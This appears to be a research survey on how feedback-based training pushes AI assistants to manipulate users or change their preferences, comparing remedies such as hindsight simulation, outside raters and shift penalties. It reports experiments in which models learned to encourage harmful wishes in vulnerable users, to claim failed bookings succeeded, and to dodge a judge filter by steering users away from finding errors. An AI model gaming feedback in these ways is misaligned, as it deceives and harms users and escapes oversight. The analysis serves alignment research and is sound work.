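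Anderson and colleagues' proposal offers some protection against this. They want to use several measures instead of one, including whether the user's beliefs become more accurate. They also want users to choose the mode, hear the reasons for any disagreement and be able to overrule the assistant. They list manipulation among the failures that training should explicitly limit, but do not propose a way to measure it. Progress towards goals the user set at the start is harder to inflate by lowering expectations, but using it as a measure brings back the risk of preference lock-in if those goals should have changed.

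They would also use the follow-up surveys only for evaluation until researchers had validated them for training. A survey that plays no part in training gives the AI no reward for changing the answers. A company could train on approval of individual replies and use the surveys to check its overseers' forecasts. If it then kept whichever version of the model got the best survey results, it would again be selecting for influence over the answers, though far more weakly than if it rewarded the model for the answers after every conversation.

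## Collecting feedback after the outcome or from someone else

Chatbot users usually rate a reply as soon as they have read it. They don't yet know how the advice will turn out, and the reply itself may have swayed their judgement. A developer can instead collect the rating after the user has seen the consequences, or from someone the system had no chance to influence.

### What models learn from their users' ratings

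In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the ratings of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as those users would. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, and used the retrained model in the next round. The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, each with one or two replies.

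| Task | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

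The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned it too.

Most real users would not thank a therapist for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with a mixed population. Some users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

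The simulation exaggerates some things, since the booking software always failed and risky choices reliably led to pleasant experiences. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give ratings like these. They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" instead of tampering, because the model exploited flaws in how people rate and did not need to change their values. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models will exploit a user's weaknesses than that they will alter a user's preferences.

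A milder version of the problem reached users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, it is unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

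User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to launch the update. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' response, released the update, and began withdrawing it three days later.

### Rating the outcome instead of the promise

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But Anderson and colleagues point out that effects on well-being arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so training comes to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. Waiting for real consequences also means that some people are harmed before the feedback arrives.

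Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. Their method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In an online shop, it works like this:

1. **Advice.** A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution asks an assistant about three models. The assistant can see every product's details, but the customer can't.
2. **Decision.** The customer buys one of the televisions or leaves without buying.
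3. **Simulated outcome.** A second AI model, the simulator, works out what happens next, such as whether the new television has 8K resolution.
4. **Rating.** The customer learns the outcome and then judges the assistant, usually by comparing it with another shop's assistant.
5. **Training.** The assistant becomes more likely to give advice like that of the preferred assistant.

During training, a language model plays the customer as well. Without the third step, the procedure would be ordinary RLHF, and the customer would have to guess how the purchase would turn out. The assistant could then gain by making that guess more optimistic.

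Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, s the true state of the world, and U the value to the customer of what they go on to do. An immediate rating reflects

E[U(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs, b(s | z).

A hindsight rating reflects

E[U(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs, P(s | w),

where w is the information given to the simulator. The customer's state of mind appears in both expressions because it determines what they buy. But in the second it no longer determines what the product turns out to be.

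This works only if w leaves out the conversation. Suppose a television has a 10% chance of having 8K resolution, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The assistant falsely claims that it does, which raises the customer's estimate to 90%. The customer now expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0 for leaving without a television, so the assistant scores higher under immediate feedback by making the false claim. A simulator without access to the claim still uses 10%, which makes the purchase worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the assistant scores higher by being honest. If the simulator's prompt included the conversation, its estimate might also rise to 90%, and the assistant could gain by deceiving it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt.

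The simulator's errors do not give the assistant a reason to lie to it, because they do not depend on what the assistant told the customer. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing a large simulator with the small model they were training, and the less accurate simulations still helped. However, an assistant that cannot change the simulator's errors may still learn to exploit them. If the simulator overestimates how long cheap televisions last, the assistant can earn better ratings by steering customers towards them.

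### How well hindsight worked

Liang and colleagues scored "true utility" as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. With immediate feedback, one version of the assistant, based on Llama-2-7B, earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With hindsight simulation, its rating was 0.41 and its true utility 0.18. With the small simulator, its true utility was 0.12.

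They then tested another pair of assistants, based on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the two assistants and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether the product met the requirement, and buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight simulation |
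|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide. People were almost equally satisfied with an assistant that helped them and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. But the test was small in scope. It took about five minutes, the assistants used prewritten replies, and each purchase had a clear right answer that a simulator could check.

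Even in this setting, the assistant could exploit what the customer did not find out. Liang and colleagues mostly used "partial hindsight", which reveals limited information about the outcome. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant recommended a $950 machine as the only suitable one, although a $770 machine also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 machine, which met the requirement, and had no way to learn about the cheaper one. By the paper's formula, the true utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, so the loss was modest. "Oracle hindsight" gives the rater all the relevant information, but real customers rarely have it.

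A larger gap in hindsight feedback is that people may never learn about an option they turned down. A traveller whom the booking assistant talks out of visiting New York never learns what the trip would have been like, whereas one who was falsely told that a booking had succeeded would discover the lie on arriving without a ticket. Similarly, people in the shopping study who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating.

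The simulation also has to run long enough. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ at each step, and each reward lies between r_min and r_max, then stopping after N steps can misstate the difference between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most about 3.1 points when N is 10 and 0.05 when N is 50. Liang and colleagues use this bound to show that a long enough simulation can bring feedback as close as desired to the ideal. They assume that the person's preferences stay the same throughout, and they acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture complicated chains of events.

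Hindsight ratings also don't measure how the assistant brought about the outcome. In *MONA*'s loan task, a model learned to sway a reader through tone when approval depended on the reader's decision. Similarly, an assistant could frighten a customer into buying the right television and earn a good hindsight rating. The customer will also remember the conversation, so flattery may still raise the rating.

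### When the changed person approves

The formulas above use the same θ for the customer's preferences before and after the conversation, so the method can correct Alice's false expectations but isn't designed to handle changes in what she wants. If her assistant tells her that a burger is healthy, she will learn otherwise from her next test results, and her rating will fall. But if it persuades her to stop caring about her health, the same results won't lower her rating.

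The result depends on which Alice gives the rating. In the shopping experiments, the simulated customer was given the original requirement again when asked for a judgement. A simulated Alice with similar instructions would still want to eat well, so the assistant would gain nothing by talking her out of it. This amounts to current-preference evaluation with better information about the outcome, and it carries the same risk of preference lock-in. If the developer instead asks the real Alice six months later, her rating will reflect preferences that the assistant has helped to shape.

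Carroll and colleagues call the second approach the final-reward objective. It scores every step by the preferences that the person has at the end:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

The usual argument for collecting feedback after the outcome is that people understand their experiences better in retrospect. The earlier ten-step clickbait example supports this. A recommender that maximised real-time reward did best by showing nine pieces of news and then clickbait. Under final reward, the disillusioned user would rescore the whole sequence, giving 4 points to each piece of news and none to the clickbait. The total would be 36, against 100 for news alone, so the recommender would do better to show only news.

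For Bob, looking back makes things worse:

| Number of steps | Leaving Bob alone, under either objective | Always influencing him, real-time reward | Always influencing him, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |

Real-time reward at least counts natural Bob's objection to the first conspiracy theory. Final reward uses influenced Bob's approval instead, so the system gains reward by converting him even when the process lasts a single step. Carroll and colleagues describe this as "carte blanche" for influence. Final reward discourages influence that people come to resent, such as clickbait, but rewards influence that makes them approve of what happened to them.

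They consider standard RLHF similar to this objective, because raters compare replies after reading them, when the replies may already have swayed them.

### Asking someone the AI has not influenced

An outside rater can keep the standards that the user has lost. If Alice's assistant talks her out of caring about her health, a dietitian who evaluates the assistant will still care about it. This works only if the rater judges Alice's interests independently. A rater who just asks whether she is satisfied will pass her changed preferences back into training.

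Outside raters are also harder to target. A chatbot often has a good deal of information about its user, but Williams and colleagues note that it usually has none about the annotator who will evaluate the conversation. Suppose, with invented scores, that 98% of people give 8 points to sound advice about drinking and 1 point to encouragement to drink. The other 2% give sound advice 3 points and encouragement 10. If users score their own conversations, a model that can identify one of these vulnerable users gets 7 more points by encouraging them than by giving sound advice. If a randomly chosen outsider scores the conversation instead, encouragement gets an average of 1.18 points and sound advice 7.9, whoever the user is, so the model has no incentive to treat the vulnerable user differently.

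This protection weakens if raters hold the conversations themselves, because they may reveal their own weaknesses. It also doesn't stop tactics that work on most people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models learned through RLHF to mislead outside annotators about factual and coding questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise attributes sycophancy to the preferences people express rather than to errors in learning them. If most raters prefer agreement, replacing one rater with another will not remove the bias. The paper takes this as support for feedback based on explicit rules or supervision by other models, though its analysis assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation.

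Outsiders and users seem to judge the same advice differently. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but eleven AI models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

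Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher for quality and trusted it more. Training on these ratings would favour the model that left people more convinced they were right.

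The Reddit voters are an imperfect standard because they hear only one side. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the human responses probably reflect American norms. An outsider may also misunderstand what the user values. Alice's dietitian might penalise an assistant for helping her enjoy a birthday cake she wanted after careful thought.

In a more recent test, users' approval of an assistant did not match how useful it was. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, ranging from "objective" to strongly sycophantic, with one version left at its default. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. But in studies with 398 people, participants found the objective version less respectful and less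 satisfying than any of the others.

In one of these studies, participants wrote emails, revised them with the assistant's feedback, and submitted them to an AI grader that did not know which version of the assistant they had used. The grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. Users were less satisfied with the objective assistant, but its greater accuracy made their work neither detectably better nor worse. In the other study, where participants discussed policy questions, the version of the assistant did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions. Users also rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the default, so more flattery does not always increase approval.

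### Using an AI judge as a filter

Paying people to read every conversation would be expensive, and users might not want strangers to read about their drinking. Williams and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, removing conversations it classified as harmful before they could become examples to imitate. They tried a general question about harm, a set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a low cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples to avoid.

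Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. The judge caught much of the harmful material in the therapy and politics tasks, but the model could still learn to behave badly from the borderline conversations that remained. The judge missed more harmful material in the booking and risky-choice tasks.

In the booking task, the filter also changed how the model manipulated users. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to raise doubts about the trip so that the user would give up on booking and never hear about the error. The user would eventually have discovered the false claim, but might never have noticed being steered away from booking.

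The filter left the original incentive in place, because users' ratings still determined which of the remaining conversations the model imitated. Training therefore favoured responses that pleased users and that the judge didn't flag. An agent in Uesato and colleagues' simulated world had evaded a tampering detector in a similar way, by moving the blocks a little at a time. A developer could instead have the outside judge supply the whole reward, so that the model would no longer be rewarded just for pleasing the user. The model might then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, but it would have less incentive to look for vulnerable users.

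Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did not work well either. In the therapy task, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was still manipulating people.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped the judge much. When Williams and colleagues gave a model from the therapy task a private scratchpad, the model nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

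### How people rate replies that disempower them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for related problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. It counts an interaction as disempowering if it leads someone to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. The study used an automated classifier to measure mainly the potential for such harm, because a single transcript rarely shows what the person did next. The most common type of severe potential, for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

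They also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This held whether the potential harm was to beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Ratings were more divided in conversations with signs that the harm had happened. They were well below average when people had acted against their values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then feeling that it "wasn't me", but above average when people had adopted false beliefs. Later feedback can therefore record a harm that the person has recognised, but people who still believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to mark the assistant down. The low ratings for regretted actions partly result from the method, since the classifier counted expressions of regret among the signs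 of harm.

These data do not show that people prefer disempowering replies to better ones. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who choose to leave ratings may also differ from other users.

Sharma and colleagues separately tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. A preference model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and its scores then serve as the reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, generated up to 32 replies to each, and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more replies selects more strongly for whatever the model scores highly. The share of disempowering replies should therefore have risen with the number of candidates if the model tended to score such replies higher than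 others, and fallen if it tended to score them lower. The share did not change substantially.

The preference model thus lacked the strong preference for disempowering replies that raw user ratings might suggest, but it did little to prevent them. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader that identified disempowering replies sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". If such a grader supplied the reward, an assistant could get a better score by adding the phrase while still making the user's decisions.

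## What the methods must know about how people change

A developer who trains a shopping assistant with hindsight has to simulate what a television can do. A developer who penalises a video platform for changing Nina's interest in cycling has to predict how months of videos chosen by the platform would change her, and what she would have liked without them. The table orders the methods by how much a designer must know about people to use them, from least to most.

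| What the designer must estimate | Methods that need it | What this requires knowing about people |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | Current-preference evaluation, frozen preference model, decoupled approval | What they want or approve of now |
| Consequences of a decision | Hindsight simulation | Their later actions, where the outcome depends on them |
| Feedback they would have given | Counterfactual reward functions | How they would answer in circumstances that never arose |
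| Preferences under a default policy | Natural-shifts objective, path-specific objectives with a default policy | How their tastes would develop without the AI's choices |
| Full responses to a new policy | Penalties and caps on predicted shifts | How their tastes and choices would develop with the new system and without it |

The order is partly a matter of judgement. Simulating the results of medical advice could take more knowledge of people than predicting a survey answer. Feedback ranks below preferences because a company can run the safe policy on some users and compare their answers with its predictions, but nobody can observe a preference directly. Even current-preference evaluation needs a model of behaviour if the AI plans ahead, as it did with Charlie's drinking.

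The methods that require the least knowledge of how people change also give the weakest guarantees. Current-preference evaluation, for example, does not measure whether people's preferences have changed. A designer who wants to limit that change has to predict it.

### Different causes of the same clicks

A platform sees Nina's clicks and needs an assumption about how her preferences produce them. Suppose she chooses between a cycling video and a neutral one, and picks cycling with probability

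1 / (1 + e^(−pw)),

where w is how much she enjoys a good cycling video and p is how likely she thinks this one is to be good. She picks cycling 73% of the time in January and 88% in October. Two invented models explain the change:

| Explanation | Enjoyment, w | Expected quality, p | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste changed | 2, then 4 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 73%, then 88% |
| Her belief changed | 2, then 2 | 0.5, then 1 | 73%, then 88% |

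Both models fit her clicks, and more clicks of the same kind would not show which is right. If the first is right, the platform doubled her taste for cycling, and a penalty on preference shifts should apply. If the second is right, she learned that the videos were good, and there is nothing to penalise. (If they are not good, the platform may have misled her, which is a different fault.) She may also have formed a habit of opening cycling videos, or another site she used for them may have closed. Asking her what she expects from the videos would help distinguish these explanations.

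Carroll and colleagues consider a known choice model almost necessary for their penalty, because without one the designer must infer from the same clicks both how preferences change and how they lead to choices. The remaining ambiguity did little harm in their simulation. They restricted the network's estimates to combinations of bell-shaped distributions around a circle, which suited their simulated users but may not suit real ones.

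Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved that some biases leave no trace in behaviour. Their hypothetical user repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results as they perceive them. Let μ be an option's true success rate, u the chance that the user perceives a success as a success, and v the chance that they mistake a failure for one. The success rate they experience is

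ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

If an option works 40% of the time, and the user notices every success but mistakes half the failures for successes, they will see a success rate of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. An unbiased user whose option works 70% of the time would behave exactly the same. An AI that sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user it has, however long it watches. The proof assumes that both users start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, and that the AI cannot see the outcomes. If the AI knew that the option worked 40% of the time, it could tell the two users apart.

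Confirmation bias is easier to detect, because a user with this bias discounts an option's failures more heavily the surer they are of it. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect the bias by making a confident user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it.

### Situations missing from the data

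Suppose a platform has never shown anyone more than three conspiracy videos in a row, and a new recommender would show Bob fifty. Any prediction about Bob by the end is an extrapolation, because nobody in the logs has been in his position. The penalty method often has this problem because its simulated clicks build up histories that no real user has had. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will be varied enough, since they usually come from many different policies. Variety helps most with predicting single steps, because a long sequence can be new even if every item in it is familiar.

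Errors can also build up over a simulated debate, because each round starts from the beliefs that the previous round produced, and these may look less and less like real people's beliefs. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) call this simulation drift in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They infer the risk from a single-round experiment, in which language models did badly unless they were given each person's real starting view. They did not measure drift over several rounds.

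### Effects that no experiment can measure

A path-specific objective can require a quantity that no experiment could reveal. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when this happens. Suppose the action affects a variable W along a path that counts, and W affects the outcome along one path that counts and another that the designer has excluded. Two causal models can then predict the same results for every possible experiment but give different sizes for the effect.

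One example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients got only the antibiotics they would have had without it. The researcher must assume that a patient has the pneumonia AZT causes, to count its direct harm, but also that the same patient has the lungs they would have had without AZT, to work out which antibiotics they would get. Statisticians call a variable that must take two conflicting values, as pneumonia does here, a recanting witness.

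Return visits can play the same part in a recommender. Farquhar and colleagues treat loyalty as robust and tastes as delicate, so the calculation combines the visits that would follow the candidate post with the tastes that would follow the default post. Those tastes depend on a different set of visits.

Suppose the candidate post and the default post would each bring back half the users, and the default post would give a taste for the topic to exactly the users it brings back. In the calculation, a user clicks if the candidate post would bring them back and the default post would have given them the taste. The calculated click rate is therefore 50% if both posts would bring back the same half, and zero if they would bring back opposite halves. A trial can show each user only one of the posts first, so it can measure how many users each post brings back but not how many would come back after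 either one.

The problem does not arise for effects over a single step. For longer processes, Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments cannot identify the effect. (They misstate the condition by inserting a "no", but draw the right conclusion.) A designer then has several options:

- Assume how the two cases relate. If a user's response to one post is independent of their response to the other, 25% click. If the candidate brings back everyone the default would have, 50% do. The more usual assumption, that chance influences on different variables are independent, is not enough, as *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) explains.
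- Use a simulator, which can replay the same user with both posts. This gives a definite answer, but two simulators could match every trial and still give 0% and 50%.
- Measure a different effect. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) considers one that keeps the troublesome variable at a single level throughout. Researchers can estimate it if either treatment is possible for every kind of person, no hidden causes distort the comparison, and certain variables are independent across the imagined cases. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses proxy measurements to deal with hidden causes.

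The last option changes what the recommender is rewarded for. If the designer uses the default post's visits throughout, the recommender gets no reward for winning loyal users. With the candidate's visits throughout, it can again increase its reward by changing users' tastes through extra visits.

Farquhar and colleagues note that forecasts of people's tastes remove the control incentive even when they are inaccurate. The AI may choose poor posts, but it gains nothing by changing what people like. A penalty doesn't offer this protection, because an error in the predicted shift changes how much the AI can change people's tastes without being penalized.

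### How training finds a simulator's errors

Suppose a company compares 100 recommenders, each of which would shift users' tastes by 0.3. Its simulator estimates these shifts correctly on average, but with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will be only about 0.05. If the company picks that recommender, it picks the one whose effect the simulator underestimated most, and real users' tastes will still shift by 0.3. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it tries many more policies and keeps adjusting them towards whatever the simulator scores well. It can also find systematic gaps in the simulator. For example, if the simulator leaves out friendships, a policy incurs no penalty for isolating people.

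The penalty experiment shows a mild form of this. When scored with the learned model, the unpenalised recommender trained in that model had an engagement score of 6.49, and the one trained on the true dynamics had 5.58. Their true scores were 6.40 and 7.49 respectively, so the learned model ranked the worse recommender higher.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that language models playing people who are open to persuasion were too easily swayed by repetition. They compared five leading models as persuaders with a sixth persuader that only repeated, every turn, that the claim was true or false. This persuader ranked second when the target was an ordinary language model, and first when the target's prompt also described how its beliefs were connected. It ranked last against a simulator that stored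 those beliefs as explicit probabilities and updated them by rule.

In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the ordinary simulated target's belief from 0.027 to 0.030, while repetition alone moved it to 0.92. A penalty based on that target would barely penalize GPT-5's arguments, even though GPT-5 shifted people's beliefs in the human part of the study. Moore and colleagues did not test repetition on people, so we don't know how it ranks against other tactics. But at least one of the three simulators must be wrong, and a system would learn different tactics depending on which one it was trained against.

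### How closely simulated users match real ones

The experiments on therapy chatbots, house sellers and shopping assistants all trained models on simulated people. According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), researchers have mostly checked such simulations against fixed opinions and survey answers, and know less about whether simulated people change their minds as real people do.

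Pohl and colleagues tested whether language models can predict how people's views change. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. Six models then simulated each participant. When given the person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no overall bias in either direction, but their predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The sixth was off by 0.90. When the models had to guess the starting view from demographics and personality, all six failed.

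The pattern of the errors matters for manipulation because a simulator that changes everyone's view slightly could get the average right but miss the few people whom a system changes most. Real people usually kept their view, but those who changed it often changed it a lot. The simulated people changed their views more often but by less, and their rankings of how convincing the comments were had no relation to real people's rankings. Moore and colleagues also found that about half their participants barely changed their views, while the rest changed a lot early on and then went part of the way back.

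Simulated users are also too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated customers were more cooperative, complained less and gave higher ratings, so an assistant trained on them would receive too little negative feedback.

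Better models may not fix this. In both studies, more capable models were not reliably more faithful, though neither study included the strongest systems of late 2026. It also isn't enough for a simulation to look sensible. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), human judges approved the direction of the models' first belief changes 77% of the time. This shows that the changes were plausible, but not that real people would have made them.

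Training on real behaviour is an alternative to prompting. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, trained a model on logs from a short-video platform to predict whether a user would like, share, dislike or comment on an item. They then froze it and used its predicted ratings to train a recommender. Logs record a user's response only to the item they saw, but this simulator can predict how the same user would respond to several items at the same moment. The small recommender matched or beat much larger language models on recommendation tasks. This result is evidence about predicting engagement, but the simulator does not represent preferences separately, so it cannot show whether likes rise because users are better served or because their preferences have changed.

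### Data that could test a model of preference change

In a convincing test, the developer would first predict how people's tastes will change under a policy the model has never seen, then randomly assign volunteers to that policy, a default feed or no system at all. Researchers would ask the volunteers separately about their tastes, beliefs and available alternatives before, during and well after the exposure. They would compare the full distribution of changes, because an average can hide large changes among a vulnerable 2% of people.

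Moore and colleagues tried one part of this. They matched simulated people with real people who had similar starting beliefs, and compared the simulators' errors with the differences among the real people. The three simulators' errors ranged from 0.143 to 0.145, while the difference between real people was 0.151. With 76 participants and a single claim, the simulators' errors were too close together to show which simulator was best.

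Longer studies have problems of their own. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes trials of three to twelve weeks that tracked loneliness, intimacy and dependence on chatbots. Participants drop out, volunteers differ from other users, and people who know that researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently. Questioning participants frequently can also change their answers. Software could instead estimate questionnaire scores from the conversations, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are at best weak, context-specific approximations.

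The hardest limit is ethical, because the most useful data for designing a penalty would show how manipulative systems change people, and collecting it means manipulating them. Making a favourite option fail repeatedly, as the test for confirmation bias requires, might be acceptable with film recommendations but not with medical advice. No ethics board should let researchers assign people with addictions to a chatbot that encourages them to drink. Moore and colleagues had ethical approval, let participants stop at any time, and told them afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. Those safeguards may be enough for a ten-minute debate, but an explanation at the end of a six-month study would not restore a friendship that a participant had lost during it. Records of months of private conversations are also sensitive, and an accurate simulator of persuasion could help someone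 train a better manipulator.

Companies can more easily justify experiments that reduce influence, such as giving some consenting users a chronological feed. These experiments would test predictions about a default policy, but they would provide much less evidence about what a new, more persuasive system would do. Setting a penalty requires predicting the effects of that new system.

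## Helpful influence that the objectives also rule out

Even a perfect model of how people change would not show which changes are good for them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) assume that the designer knows a person's preference dynamics exactly, and they still find no objective that separates good changes from bad ones. An objective that blocks manipulation can also block teaching, therapy and honest advice, which are often the reason for building an assistant.

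Three invented cases show what a designer could lose:

- Maya wants only to pass a statistics exam. Her AI tutor can set exam drills, or projects that would make her curious about the subject.
- Tom asks a therapy assistant to help him avoid social events, which frighten him. Successful therapy would leave him wanting friends more than he wants to avoid embarrassment.
- Omar plans to retire at 55. His AI adviser works out that his savings would run out when he is 72, and he decides to work until 60.

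### How the methods treat the three cases

An objective can forbid a change, penalise it, leave it unrewarded or reward it.

| Method | Maya's interest and Tom's new wishes | Omar's new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Current-preference evaluation | Unrewarded | Unrewarded if the AI scores his plan to retire at 55, rewarded if it scores a comfortable old age |
| Path-specific objective | Unrewarded | Unrewarded if his plans or beliefs count as delicate, otherwise rewarded |
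| Penalty on predicted shifts | Penalised | Penalised, unless the penalty counts only false beliefs |
| Cap on shifts | Allowed up to the cap, forbidden beyond it | The same |
| Short horizon | Unrewarded, because the benefit comes later | Rewarded if Omar values the news at once |
| Decoupled approval | Rewarded only if the user already approves of the steps involved | The same |
| Overseer or outside rater | Rewarded if that person values the change | The same |
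| Hindsight evaluation by the changed person | Rewarded if they are glad of it | The same |

Omar's case is the easiest to fix. His plan to retire at 55 came from a more basic wish for a comfortable life, which the adviser's figures did not change. A designer who scores outcomes by that wish and models Omar's beliefs separately can reward the adviser for telling the truth. The same approach is harder to use for Tom, because his basic wish might be to feel safe or to have company, and the designer would have to decide which.

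Most of the methods only leave Maya's interest unrewarded, but that can be enough to stop a tutor from awakening it. Suppose she initially values a drill at 5 points and a project at 3. After one project she develops a lasting interest and values projects at 10, while drills stay at 5. Over ten lessons, her initial preferences give drills a total of 50 points and projects 30. A tutor rewarded by those preferences loses 2 points on every project, so it never sets one. Under real-time reward, projects earn 3 + 9 × 10 = 93 points, so the tutor awakens her interest immediately. But real-time reward also leads a system to convert Bob to conspiracy theories.

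If a friend gets Maya interested instead, a tutor that updates to her current preferences at every lesson will switch to projects, but it has no incentive to create such an interest itself.

An assistant can still change someone's preferences as a by-product of doing what it is rewarded for. If Tom's assistant is rewarded for reducing his panic attacks, and the best way to do that is gradual practice at meeting people, the practice may also change what he wants. Maya's interest gets no such indirect help if it does nothing to raise her exam mark.

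### Forbidding any departure from natural change

Constrained real-time reward is the strictest of the objectives in the 2024 paper. It maximises real-time reward while forbidding any influence on the person's cognitive state:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

Under this rule, Maya's tutor can't set projects and Tom's assistant can't treat him, although the tutor can still set drills and the assistant can still comfort Tom. Because θ includes beliefs, Omar's adviser can't tell him anything he wouldn't have learned anyway.

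The rule also forbids preventing a change. If Maya would have come to hate statistics by struggling alone, a tutor that explained it well enough to prevent this would break the rule.

### Privileging a chosen standard

A designer can instead pick one set of preferences, θ*, and score everything by it:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*).

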